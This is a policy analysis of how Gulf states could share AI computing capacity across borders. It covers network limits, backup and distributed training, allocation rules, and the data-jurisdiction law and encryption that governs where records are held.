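The chips also have to be installed and running. Humain could publish their number and type, and an auditor could confirm the figures. A purchase agreement or export approval would not be enough, because chips can be bought or approved for export without being installed. At least one neighbouring government would then need a contract for a stated number of GPUs or GPU-hours, and a public service running on those GPUs.

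Two deadlines in 2027 will indicate whether access is likely to last. Gulf data centres with large Chinese customers must obtain licences by 17 February, and the approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April unless BIS extends them. As of early December 2026, the United States has approved large chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and some American chips are running in the kingdom. No GCC government has announced that it has reserved any of these chips in a neighbour's data centre.

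## Running one state's computing work in another

After a Kuwaiti ministry gets the right to use chips in Riyadh, its engineers still have to move its data there and get its software running. The GCC states could share computing in four ways. The easiest is to keep backup sites for one another. They could also send AI requests to whichever data centre has free chips, or place jobs that can wait in a common queue. The hardest is to train one AI model at several sites at once.

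### What distance and network capacity allow

A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 km of fibre, so a message and its reply take at least 10 milliseconds. Real networks are slower because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. Nvidia measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between data centres about 1,000 km apart in Chicago and Virginia.

For large amounts of data, the capacity of the line matters much more than distance. One petabyte is 8 million gigabits, so it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, to cross a 100-gigabit line. The table gives similar calculations for other kinds of work, assuming the line carries nothing else.

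| What crosses the border | Size | At 100 gigabits per second | At 1 Tbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First full copy of a large archive | 1 petabyte | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Data for a research job | 100 terabytes | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| One day's changes to the archive, if 1% changes | 10 terabytes | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| Full set of 16-bit updates for a trillion-parameter AI model | 2 terabytes | 160 seconds | 16 seconds |
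| Long written question to an AI model | 10 kilobytes | Under a microsecond | Under a microsecond |

A government can wait 22 hours for a backup copy if it starts before anything goes wrong, but starting after an attack is too late. Sending written questions to an AI model works without difficulty over these distances. Training a model across sites is harder because they may have to exchange updates every few seconds for months.

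### Backup sites

Suppose a Bahraini hospital wants a backup in Kuwait. Its engineers copy the patient records there and install the same software. They send every later change as it happens, which takes less than 1 gigabit per second on average if 10 terabytes change each day. If the main site stops responding, they activate the backup and redirect staff to it. Before switching back, they have to copy the new records back to Bahrain.

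The hospital can choose whether to wait for the backup site in Kuwait to confirm each change. If it waits, it loses nothing in a failure, but at a distance of 1,000 km each change takes at least 10 milliseconds. A database that must make changes one at a time could then make at most 100 per second, or about 48 at the delay Nvidia measured. If the hospital doesn't wait, the database runs at full speed but may lose the last few seconds of changes in a failure. A bank would probably wait for confirmation of each payment and choose a nearby backup site. The small loss would be tolerable for most hospital records.

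Backup also has the lowest hardware requirements of any form of sharing, because many government services run on ordinary servers. Both sites need compatible database software, the same encryption keys, and a way to check users' identities that doesn't depend on the main site. Doctors couldn't use an intact copy in Kuwait if the only server that can check their passwords had burned down with the main site. Billing can be simple, with a monthly fee for storage and reserved machines and an extra charge when the backup takes over.

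The most dangerous failure happens when the cable breaks but both sites keep running. Kuwait's system may take over while Bahrain's is still working, leaving the hospital with two conflicting sets of records. Engineers usually prevent this by allowing a site to take charge only if it can reach a third site, which six cooperating states would easily find.

Continuous copying also copies mistakes. If an attacker encrypts the records in Bahrain, the damage reaches Kuwait within seconds, so the hospital needs older copies that nobody can alter. The operator in Kuwait might also rent the reserved machines to someone else because the hospital hasn't used them for three years. Regular tests would reveal this.

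### Sending AI requests to free capacity

When a user sends a question to an AI model, routing software can choose which data centre processes it. The software checks who the user is and where the data may go, compares the load at each site, forwards the question and records the cost. The network is rarely the obstacle. Even a million 10-kilobyte questions per second would need only 80 gigabits per second, although images and video would need far more.

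Cloud companies already run computing work across borders. Amazon's Bedrock service lets customers choose whether their requests can go to AWS regions worldwide or must stay within one geography, according to *HACO* (2026). A Gulf service would need a similar setting for each type of request, since some data may not legally leave its country.

Sending a request far away can even be faster. *WANSpec* (2026) measured response times from seven AWS regions over three days. From three of the regions, the 95th-percentile wait for the start of an answer (exceeded by only 5% of requests) was shortest when the request went to another continent. The paper concluded that queues for busy chips can cause more delay than distance. It inferred the queues from response times, but the explanation is plausible because an intercontinental round trip takes only a fraction of a second.

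The Gulf would benefit less from sharing computing power than a worldwide cloud does. *SkyWalker* (2025) describes how cloud providers can reserve enough chips for the global peak in demand and move requests between regions that are busy at different times. But the UAE and Oman are only one hour ahead of the other four GCC states, so all six are busy at about the same time. If each needs 1,000 GPUs at its daily peak, together they will need nearly 6,000. Weekends help a little, because the UAE takes Saturday and Sunday off while the others take Friday and Saturday.

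Both sites must have the same version of the model, or the answer to a question may depend on which site handles it. The chips can differ as long as the model runs well on each type. Billing is easier than for most shared computing because the operator can charge by the amount of text processed, whichever chip is used.

Long conversations are harder to move. A model stores intermediate results from earlier in a conversation to avoid recalculating them. If the next question goes to another country, the new site has to repeat that work. *SkyWalker*'s routing software therefore keeps each user or session at the same site where possible while spreading the load.

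In *Solyx AI Grid*, Bernhard and Katla (2026) tested their own routing system on nine Nvidia GPUs in three American data centres. The system took account of chip condition and network delays, and updated its routes in 0.2 milliseconds. This suggests that choosing a site adds almost no delay, but nine GPUs are too few to show how a national service would handle a sudden surge in demand.

A rush of redirected requests could spread a failure from one state to the next. If a data centre in Qatar goes down and the software sends all its requests to Bahrain, Bahrain's own users may find their service too slow to use. The software then moves those users to Kuwait, which has the same problem. Each site therefore needs a limit on how many foreign requests it accepts, even if some users get an error message.

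### Jobs that can wait

Much computing is not urgent. A ministry may want to transcribe 40 years of recorded speeches, or a university may want to simulate dust storms. The user would submit the software, the data's location, the type and number of chips needed, and a deadline. Scheduling software would then find a site with free chips, copy the data there, run the job, save its progress regularly and send the results home.

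Whether a job is worth moving depends on how long the transfer takes compared with the computing. Moving 100 terabytes over a 100-gigabit line takes 2.2 hours, less than 1% of the length of a ten-day job. Spending 22 hours moving a petabyte for six hours of computing would make sense only if the data stayed there for later jobs.

If a site's operators need their chips back, they can pause a job and let it resume elsewhere. To continue training a trillion-parameter model, engineers have to move the model and its training state, which together are about three times the size of the model alone. With 16-bit numbers, that is roughly 6 terabytes, which takes eight minutes to transfer at 100 gigabits per second.

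Researchers at Google have also tried adding spare chips to a running training job. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model while simulating chips that became free for part of each day. When the number of chips temporarily doubled, their method finished the same amount of work in 25% less time. A conventional method took 2% longer than it did with no extra chips, because moving the model and exchanging updates over long distances took more time than the extra chips saved.

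Compatibility is a bigger problem here than for AI requests, because users bring their own software. Humain has both Nvidia and AMD chips, and programs written for Nvidia's CUDA software often need changes before they run well on AMD's. Users could package their programs in a standard form, but they would still need a tested version for each type of chip.

Billing also requires a way to convert hours on one chip into hours on another. An hour on a B300 equals about 3.8 hours on an H100 by the speed measure in the US export rules. A job that depends more on memory than on processing speed might gain much less, so the operator would have to set prices from tests with real programs.

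The typical failure is that a job never finishes because more urgent work keeps interrupting it. A scheduler can prevent this by raising a job's priority the longer it waits, or by guaranteeing it a minimum amount of computing each week.

### Training one model across several sites

To train a model at two sites, engineers usually give each site a copy of the model and different data. Each site calculates changes to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its answers. The sites then exchange these updates, combine them and continue from the same new version.

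If each round of computing takes five seconds and the trillion-parameter exchange takes 16 seconds at 1 Tbps, the chips are idle about three-quarters of the time. Limiting the exchange to 5% of the computing time would require a 64 Tbps line, more than three times the 18 Tbps of international capacity that Saudi Arabia reports. Engineers can build much bigger lines or exchange less data.

**Building bigger lines.** The research group Epoch AI worked out what it would take to train a model with 72 trillion parameters across 23 American sites in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. The sites would need a 4,800 km ring of fibre with 6,000 Tbps between neighbouring sites, which Epoch AI estimated would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centres. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated fibre network for jobs too big for one site.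 The company has connected AI data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta this way, according to its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

Nvidia has tested the approach over a distance relevant to the Gulf. It trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, first in one data centre and then split equally between sites in Chicago and Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. The split version ran at over 96% of the single-site speed, which shows that a model can be trained across that distance. Nvidia didn't publish the capacity of the line between the sites, so the test doesn't show how much network capacity a Gulf project would have to buy.

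**Exchanging less data.** DiLoCo, a method Google researchers introduced in 2023, also lets each site work alone for many rounds before it sends its accumulated changes. A newer version divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one piece per round while the chips keep working. For a trillion-parameter model, each piece would be about 83 gigabytes and take nearly seven seconds to send at 100 gigabits per second. Compressing the updates from 16 bits per value to 4 would cut that to under two seconds, well within a five-second round.

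Nobody has published a test of this version at that size. The largest test between distant sites trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions connected at only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). Training ran at about the same speed as in a single data centre and more than 20 times as fast as with a conventional method over the same connections. The comparison with the conventional method overstates the new method's advantage, because the team had not reserved the extra network capacity that a conventional method needs, according to the technical paper.

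In simulations with eight data centres, the method reduced the required bandwidth from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second. The average benchmark score was slightly lower, at 64.1% against 64.4% for conventional training. Results on individual skills differed more. After further training, a 5-billion-parameter model scored 18.6% on a knowledge test, against 21.4% for the conventional version, but it outperformed that version in mathematics.

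The method also tolerates breakdowns well, because a failed site doesn't stop the others. The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. The system did useful work 88% of the time. Google's announcement compares this with 27% for conventional training, but the fairer comparison is with a conventional system that can continue with fewer chips, which reached 58%.

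In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Participants each contributed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and exchanged updates once every 30 rounds. They sent only the largest changes, in very few bits, which made each exchange more than 146 times smaller than a full set of 32-bit updates. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against Llama 2's 84.3%.

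These results show that the method works for useful models, but Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two models were trained on different data. The team also had to lengthen its training schedule because fewer volunteers took part than planned.

Estimates of the quality loss differ. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), which draws on an earlier study, estimates that training at eight sites with DiLoCo is like having a third less computing power. In Google's newer experiments, a small gap in quality disappeared once the models had trained on enough data. Google tested relatively small models, so a Gulf project should allow for some loss.

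Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting scores, is easier to divide. One site can produce the attempts while another updates the model. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a test in which 16 GPUs in one data centre trained a 9-billion-parameter model and 8 in another produced the attempts. With a basic method, each of the 8 GPUs waited 7.8 seconds for every new version of the model. When the system sent one copy to the second data centre and distributed it there, only two of the 8 waited, for 2.5 seconds.

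All the sites need compatible software and number formats. Google has combined two generations of its own chips, but combining Nvidia and AMD chips would be harder. The partners also have to check each other's contributions, since one faulty or malicious site can damage the shared model. *Covenant-72B* describes testing whether updates improved the model before accepting them. Governments would also have to decide who owns the resulting model.

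The Gulf states have little technical reason yet to train a single model across data centres in several countries. Using one campus is simpler, and one large Saudi or Emirati data centre could train any model the six are likely to build together. The best reason to use several sites is that each country could keep its training data at home and send only model updates. That would reduce the legal difficulties but not remove them, because the updates can reveal information about the training data.

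### How Europe shares its supercomputers

The closest precedent for sharing computers among governments is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers. The EU and the host countries divide each machine's time roughly according to what they paid. The EU's share is open to researchers, public authorities and companies in EU member states and certain associated countries, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. A scientist in Portugal, for example, can compete for time on a machine in Finland.

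EuroHPC awards most of this time through calls for proposals. In the regular call, successful applicants receive a fixed number of node-hours (hours on one of the machine's servers) to use over one year. They can wait up to four months after a cut-off date for access, according to EuroHPC JU. Only two cut-offs were listed for LUMI, the Finnish machine, in 2026, on 30 March and 4 September. A researcher who missed the first by a day could therefore wait about nine months for access. EuroHPC JU also offers smaller amounts for testing and development within two to three weeks.

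This suits planned research, but it would not help a ministry that had just lost its data centre in a fire. EuroHPC is also more a collection of separate machines than a single pool. LUMI uses AMD GPUs and Italy's Leonardo uses Nvidia's, so a project that moves between them may have to adapt its software.

Some projects get computing time outside the ordinary competition. In November 2026 the governing board endorsed Destination Earth, a European project to simulate the planet, to receive time for 2027 and 2028, according to EuroHPC JU. A Gulf scheme could set aside time for a joint weather or health project in the same way.

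EuroHPC's public awards show how much computing time projects may use, but not how much they actually use. A Gulf operator should publish both figures. Otherwise, a government could keep a large allocation it didn't need while other users waited.

### China's national computing network

China has tried to share computing on a much larger scale. Its "East Data, West Computing" programme encouraged companies and local governments to build data centres in western provinces, where electricity is cheap, to serve customers in the east, but they built far more data centres than they could fill.

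The available figures for the use of computing capacity in China are low but not directly comparable. A state research centre found that privately held servers used less than 5% of the capacity of their central processors, according to The Star's *Tech war* (2024), but that figure excludes AI chips. In July 2025 TechRadar reported that many data centres were running at 20–30% of capacity. Use has probably risen since then, because demand for AI in China has grown enormously.

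Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* describes a government plan to connect the data centres and sell their surplus capacity through a coordinated cloud service. China doesn't divide this capacity among provinces according to what each contributed, which is how EuroHPC's members share theirs. According to the article, the two main obstacles are delays between distant sites and the difficulty of combining Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, which use different software.

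By June 2026 a national monitoring system covered about 72% of China's AI computing capacity, according to China Daily (2026). Monitoring is the sensible place to start, because a scheduler needs data on which chips are free before it can send work to them. But customers can't necessarily use the chips that the system monitors. China has been working on sharing computing capacity for years with one national government and one legal system, so six Gulf governments are unlikely to do it quickly.

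China's experience also shows the risk of building computing capacity before finding users for it. Saudi Arabia offers its neighbours cheap electricity and land, much as western China offered them to the east, but these are of little use to customers whose software won't run on the chips there.

### Quotas, markets and emergency rights

Saudi Arabia has not published any rule for dividing shared computing among the GCC states. The simplest rule would be a fixed quota for each state. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which several European states fund jointly, has a useful formula. Its *Guidelines on distribution of computer resources* (2017) set aside up to 10% of its computing for special projects, then divide the rest among the states, 35% equally and 65% by financial contribution.

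Suppose the Gulf states shared 10,000 GPUs and set aside 1,000 for joint projects. The table divides the other 9,000, assuming the states pay in the same proportions as for the electricity link.

| State | By contribution only | With ECMWF's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 2,844 | 2,374 |
| Kuwait | 2,403 | 2,087 |
| UAE | 1,386 | 1,426 |
| Qatar | 1,053 | 1,209 |
| Bahrain | 810 | 1,052 |
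| Oman | 504 | 853 |

The equal portion gives Oman 69% more GPUs, most of them from the shares of Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. That might be a reasonable concession to get the smaller states to join. The proportions would need to change, since they reflect savings on power plants.

Quotas are predictable, but they waste capacity when a state has no work to run. To keep governments from saving up their hours and all trying to use them in December, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) spreads each country's allocation over 13 four-week periods and can limit a country to twice its normal share when the system is very busy. At quieter times, a country can use more.

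**A market** would put idle chips to use more quickly. States could sell unused quotas, and companies could bid for the rest. The operator could also see from prices which chips customers want. But prices would rise sharply after an attack, when a damaged state most needed computing, and the richest buyer might be a foreign AI company. A state could protect itself by paying a small annual fee for the right to rent a set number of GPUs at a fixed price.

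**Emergency rights** would let a state use chips that others were already using. The rules would have to define an emergency, name who declares it and limit how long it lasts. A technical operator should make the first decision within minutes, because ministers may take days to meet. The state should pay for what it uses, at a price that rises after a week or two to give it a reason to repair its own data centre.

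A mixture would probably work best. Each state could have a modest guaranteed quota and buy more on the market, as with the electricity link. Emergency rights would apply first to chips running jobs that can wait, since their owners lose the least.

### Who would get priority in a shortage

Suppose a Saudi operator has 10,000 GPUs. Essential services such as hospitals and payments use 2,000, ordinary paying customers use 4,000, and jobs that can wait use the remaining 4,000. Kuwait then loses a data centre and needs 3,000 GPUs for essential services. The operator frees them by pausing jobs that can wait, without disrupting its other users.

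If Bahrain then needs another 3,000, pausing every remaining job frees only 1,000. If the operator serves states in the order they ask, Kuwait gets everything it needs and Bahrain gets a third of what it needs. The operator could instead give each state 2,000, or meet both needs in full by interrupting half of the ordinary customers.

The fairest order would rank services by how much harm an interruption would do, regardless of country. Hospitals and emergency services would come first, then payments and essential government systems, then ordinary business, then research and training. A Bahraini hospital would take priority over a Saudi shopping website. If the two states had equally urgent needs and there weren't enough GPUs for both, they could divide the available ones in proportion to their guaranteed quotas.

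The Saudi government might find that hard to accept during a war, and it would control the building. The agreement would be more credible if Saudi services also had backups in neighbouring states, because Saudi Arabia would then stand to lose something by breaking it. Commercial contracts would also have to allow interruptions. If a foreign AI company has paid for guaranteed use of half a data centre, the operator can't just give that capacity to Bahrain.

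Even a perfect order of priority would not increase the number of chips available. A regional war could exhaust the shared computing supply, just as it could exhaust shared electricity reserves, so each state would still need enough computing at home for its most essential services.

### Signs that the sharing works

The Gulf states could demonstrate backup before any other form of sharing, and they need it most. A government could switch off the main site of a real public service for a day and run the service from another GCC state, which would prove much more than a test on a specially prepared demonstration. The government should then publish how long the switch took and how much data it lost.

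For the other forms, outsiders could look for:

- a public AI service that answers requests in at least two GCC states, with monthly figures for how many cross a border;
- a common job queue, with waiting times and the GPU-hours that each country received and used;
- published quotas, prices and priorities, including the rules for interrupting work in an emergency;
- a completed exercise in which two states asked for emergency capacity at the same time.

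A jointly trained model would attract more attention than any of these, but the states could share computing successfully without one. Private companies can already keep backups in more than one Gulf country, and some customers of AWS's regions in the UAE and Bahrain probably did so before the war. As of early December 2026, no GCC government has announced a common rule for allocating chips or a cross-border test of a public service.

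## Keeping data under its owner's law

If a Kuwaiti hospital sends its patients' scans to an AI model in a Saudi data centre owned by an American cloud company, courts and police in all three countries could try to obtain the scans. Such cases should soon be common. AWS expected to open its first Saudi region in December 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026).

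### Who can demand the hospital's records

Kuwaiti courts and regulators have authority over the hospital, so they can order it to produce the records wherever it keeps them. Saudi police can enter the data centre, and a Saudi court can order the company's local staff to copy files or hand over machines. American investigators can serve a warrant on the company in the United States, which may then have to fetch the records from Saudi Arabia.

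How much each demand would achieve depends on four facts:

- where the data is stored, which determines whose police can seize the machines;
- who owns the data, which determines who must answer for it and usually which country's confidentiality rules apply;
- who runs the machines, which determines which company a court can order to make a copy;
- who holds the encryption keys, which determines whether anyone can read that copy.

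A cloud advertised as "sovereign" may settle only some of these. MEA Tech Watch's *Beyon Solutions and iGA Partner to Launch Bahrain’s First Sovereign HyperCloud* (2025) reports that the Bahraini company Beyon Solutions developed a "Sovereign HyperCloud" that is operated locally and keeps all its data in Bahrain, but runs on technology from the American company Oracle. An American court could probably obtain the data only if Oracle's engineers had access to it.

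### What the six states allow

The hospital first has to find out whether it may send the records abroad. Kuwait's telecom regulator used to sort data into four tiers. Medical records were in the third tier, which organisations could store partly abroad. Only the fourth tier, which included sensitive national and governmental information, had to stay in Kuwait. The regulator repealed this policy in 2024, and the rules have been less clear since, according to Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025).

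Kuwait's E-Transactions Law still covers health information and requires consent, a stated purpose and adequate security. A more detailed privacy regulation binds only the telecom regulator's licensees, according to Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*. The national cybersecurity centre must also authorise organisations before they store or process sensitive information abroad, according to The Legal 500's *Kuwait’s AI Revolution*. The hospital could therefore probably use the Saudi data centre if its patients consented and the cybersecurity centre authorised it.

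The other five states have different rules:

| State | Main law on personal data | Sending personal data abroad | Government, financial and health data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | Law 30 of 2018 | Banned unless an exception applies; Resolution 42 of 2022 covers transfers | No strict general rule that data must stay in the country |
| Kuwait | E-Transactions Law | Allowed with consent, a stated purpose and security | Sensitive information needs authorisation |
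| Oman | Royal Decree 6/2022 | Restricted | A 2024 bylaw covers the licensing of clouds and data centres |
| Qatar | Law 13 of 2016 | Generally allowed unless it breaks the law or could cause serious harm | Policy favours domestic clouds for government data; the central bank issued cloud rules in 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia | Royal Decree M/19 of 2021, enforced since 2024 | Allowed for certain purposes, with conditions, under Article 29 | Separate rules for classifying government data; the central bank oversees financial data |
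| UAE | Federal Decree-Law 45 of 2021 | Allowed with adequate protection abroad or other safeguards | Health data must generally stay in the country under Federal Law 2 of 2019 |

A country's written rules can make it look stricter than it is. DataGuidance describes Bahrain's law as a general prohibition on data transfers with exceptions, but Gulf Business' *Bahrain and Qatar take diverging paths on data sovereignty* presents Bahrain as more open than Qatar, and Qatar as more concerned with control over strategic digital assets. In the UAE, the financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi have their own data laws, so a company may have to follow two sets of rules in one city, according to BCLP's *The Gulf data centre opportunity and legal landscape in the GCC*.

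Saudi data rules are still changing. By July 2026, regulators had opened three consultations on the personal data law within a few months, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026). In June, the Saudi data authority allowed government bodies to earn money from licensed data products but banned them from selling the raw data.

Records sent to a second country can come under that country's law. Bahrain's data law also covers foreign businesses that use data centres in the country, according to Clyde & Co's *Bahrain issues new privacy guidelines supplementing the Personal Data Protection Law* (2022). If the Kuwaiti hospital used a Bahraini site, it might need an exception to Bahrain's transfer ban to move its own records back to Kuwait.

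A GCC-wide agreement could remove such conflicts, but no binding one is known to exist. The Middle East Institute's *Dust in the Cloud* (2021) devoted a section to the lack of a consolidated legal framework. The guiding framework that GCC telecoms ministers later adopted isn't binding. The six member states could write a short treaty that treated data sent to another member's approved data centre as if it had stayed in its home country. Saudi law already allows for such a treaty, because Article 29 lets data leave the kingdom to fulfil an agreement to which the kingdom is a party.

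### How a data embassy assigns jurisdiction

A data embassy is a facility in one country where, by agreement, data stays under another country's law. Estonia and Luxembourg made the first such agreement in 2017, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Estonia had suffered severe cyberattacks and wanted copies of its essential government systems abroad. It keeps them on its own servers in a data centre owned by Luxembourg's government. The agreement protects them much as diplomatic law protects an embassy.

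The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes this kind of treaty from a host law, under which a country offers similar terms to many foreign customers. A host law is quicker to use but gives weaker protection than a treaty, because the host government can amend or repeal it alone.

### Bahrain's law and its arrangement with Bermuda

Bahrain adopted a host law in 2018. The Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (2018) is a full English translation of its six sections. The law applies to foreign companies, governments and other organisations that use a cloud service in Bahrain, if Bahrain's Cabinet has designated both the foreign state and the data centre.

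Only the state where the customer is based then has jurisdiction over the customer's content. Content includes the software and data that the customer uploads and any results it computes from them. It does not seem to include the cloud company's own records, such as bills or login times, so Bahraini investigators might still obtain those.

Suppose a court in the customer's home state wants a file. The process has three steps:

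1. The court orders the customer or the cloud company to produce the file.
2. If the order goes to the cloud company, the company informs Bahrain's Attorney General in writing and supplies a copy of the order.
3. If the company doesn't comply, the foreign court can ask Bahrain for help. Once the order is final and nobody can appeal against it, a Bahraini judge or the Attorney General must enforce it.

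Bahrain therefore gives up its power to demand the content and has its courts assist foreign ones. It keeps the right to see each order served on a cloud company, which could be awkward for the other state. If Kuwait were investigating a suspected Bahraini spy, for example, it would not want Bahrain's Attorney General to have a copy of the order.

The decree doesn't create a tribunal for disputes between the two states. If Bahraini police demanded a foreign customer's files, the cloud company could cite the decree, but a Bahraini court would probably decide whether it applied. Bahrain's Cabinet can also remove a state or data centre from the list, and the protection then ends after 120 days. A customer could easily copy its data in that time, but finding equivalent AI chips elsewhere could take much longer.

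As of March 2020, Bahrain had not designated any states, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Diplomatic immunity for data*. It has since announced arrangements with several, including Italy in January 2025 (Information & eGovernment Authority, *Italian Republic granted sovereignty over data in Bahrain based cloud computing centers*, 2025), Malaysia in May 2025 (Trade Arabia, *Malaysia granted sovereignty over Bahrain cloud subscriber data*), and Cyprus in January 2026, under a memorandum between the two foreign ministers (Information & eGovernment Authority, *Bahrain and Cyprus sign Data Sovereignty initiative*, 2026).

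Bermuda received a certificate during its premier's visit to Bahrain in early February 2026. Its government said that nobody could access Bermudian companies' data in Bahrain without authorisation from a Bermudian court, according to Bernews' *Data Protection & Visa Agreements With Bahrain* (2026). The decree is slightly broader, as it also lets the home state's public authorities issue orders. Bermuda is a British overseas territory and probably qualifies because the decree lets Bahrain designate territories that have their own laws.

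Bahrain's Information & eGovernment Authority confirms in its announcement, *Granting Bermuda Data Sovereignty over its Data in Bahrain’s Cloud Computing Centers* (2026), that the arrangement rests on the 2018 decree. Neither government mentioned a treaty or said that any Bermudian company had data in Bahrain. The certificate is therefore good evidence that a small jurisdiction can get legal protection quickly, but it does not show how the protection would work in a dispute.

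Kuwait could ask for the same status. Bahrain has no known arrangement of this kind with another GCC state, although its Cabinet may have designated one or more without a public ceremony. The law can't protect data from physical attacks like those on AWS.

### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

Saudi Arabia has proposed a more elaborate system. Its telecom and technology regulator, the Communications, Space, and Technology Commission, invited comments on a draft Global AI Hub Law from 14 April to 14 May 2025 (*CST Publishes a Public Consultation for the Global AI Hub Law*, 2025). The draft would create three types of hub, each of which could be a whole data centre or a separate part of one. Despite its name, the draft contains no rules for AI systems.

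| Type of hub | Who runs it | Whose law applies to the data | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own use | That government's | An agreement between the two states |
| Extended | An outside operator | The foreign government's | The same, plus an agreement with the operator |
| Virtual | A cloud company incorporated in Saudi Arabia | That of the state where the customer is based | Saudi approval of the company and the foreign state |

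A Kuwaiti ministry could use a private hub for its own systems. A virtual hub would suit the hospital better, because the hospital could rent space from a cloud company without waiting for Kuwait to set up a data centre. Saudi authorities would help enforce Kuwaiti court orders, much as Bahrain's would.

The Saudi government would keep more power than Bahrain's decree expressly reserves. It could act against a virtual hub if it reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content could harm Saudi Arabia or another state, or interfere in another state's internal affairs, according to Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. That could cover a great deal, such as a neighbour's newspaper archive containing articles that Saudi officials considered harmful, though almost certainly not hospital scans.

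Private hubs would have immunities like those of diplomats, according to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025). But local authorities could intervene in emergencies, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025). Firefighters would need to enter a hub after a missile strike, for example, but a guest government would want its agreement to define an emergency narrowly and forbid anyone who enters from copying data.

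The Saudi Cabinet could also end any arrangement in order to protect national security or because diplomatic relations with the guest country had ceased. Virtual hubs would then keep their protection for at least 120 days. The agreement between the two states would set that period for the other types of hub.

The clause on diplomatic relations is a serious weakness for Qatar, because it would have let Saudi Arabia end a Qatari hub when the two countries' relations were cut by Saudi Arabia in 2017. Embassies have better protection, because the host must respect their premises and archives even after relations end. Qatar could ask for the same protection in a bilateral agreement, along with an outside arbitrator.

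There is no public record of Saudi Arabia enacting the law by early December 2026. The World Economic Forum called it a draft in May, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes it as not yet in force. In January, Bahrain's finance minister said Bahrain was still the only country with a law of this kind, according to Arab News' *Bahrain still the only country with a ‘Data Embassy’ law*. Saudi Arabia could sign a separate treaty with a neighbour, but for now the hospital can't rely on the hub rules.

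### American law and American cloud companies

Neither Bahrain nor Saudi Arabia can exempt a company from US law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a cloud company to produce data in its "possession, custody or control", even if the company stores it abroad. The law covers companies that are based in the United States, have a branch there or do business there, according to Mondaq's *Cloud usage and digital sovereignty*.

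Investigators normally need a judge's warrant to obtain the contents of the hospital's files. The company can challenge the warrant, and a court may consider whether obeying it would break another country's law. If the company lost, it would have to break either American law or the law protecting the hospital. A company with most of its business in the United States would probably obey the American court.

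The hospital might avoid the problem by choosing a Gulf company, but only if that company had few American connections. Humain plans to install some of its chips in the United States, so an American court might have jurisdiction over it too. US conditions on its chip imports could also require it to report who its customers are.

### What encryption adds

If the hospital encrypts its records before sending them and keeps the keys in Kuwait, the cloud company has only unreadable files to hand over. The CLOUD Act doesn't require companies to be able to decrypt their customers' data. Encryption also protects the records against a Saudi court order, a dishonest employee or a thief. The protection is much weaker if the cloud company manages the keys, since a court could order the company to use them.

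Processing is harder to protect than storage, because an AI model normally needs an unencrypted scan. Confidential computing uses processors that keep data encrypted in memory and block the machine's operator from reading it. Before the hospital sends its key, the processor produces a signed report identifying itself and the software it is running. The hospital's system releases the key only if the report shows the expected processor and software. Many recent server processors and Nvidia AI chips support this.

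Some of the protection's limits are most serious when the threat comes from the host country. In October 2025 researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. They extracted keys from protected Intel and AMD systems and used them to forge the signed reports, which also undermined the protection of Nvidia's AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, which an ordinary criminal would struggle to get but a government that controls the building could get easily. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed the protection to resist physical attacks of this kind.

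The hospital also has to trust the chip's designer and the software that reads the scan, since a faulty program could leak the results. The operator can still see when the hospital uses the service and how much data it sends. Encryption can't stop anyone from switching off the machines, so the hospital would need another copy of its records at home or in a third country.

The World Economic Forum recommends that data embassy agreements allow customers to encrypt data without giving anyone else the keys. It also suggests logging every request for access and having an independent body, such as a joint commission, review the system regularly. These are sensible measures, but the guest country should also receive its own copy of the log immediately, because a log that only the host could edit would be of little use.

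### Which data can cross the border safely

Alswaha claims that the Gulf states can integrate their computing while each keeps sovereignty over its data. This is true for some data but false for the most sensitive data. Weather records, maps and published statistics pose almost no problem, because it matters little if the host reads them.

Encrypted backups are nearly as easy. A Saudi data centre can store Kuwait's tax records without being able to read them, as long as the keys stay in Kuwait. If the data centre has to take over a service after an attack, it will need to process readable data, so Kuwait should decide in advance which services it is willing to run there.

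The claim is reasonable for ordinary personal data, including most hospital records, if the states combine a binding agreement with protected hardware. Some risk would remain, and a government would have to compare it with the risk of keeping everything in one country, where a single strike could destroy the records. The UAE would also have to relax its health data rules or use their exceptions.

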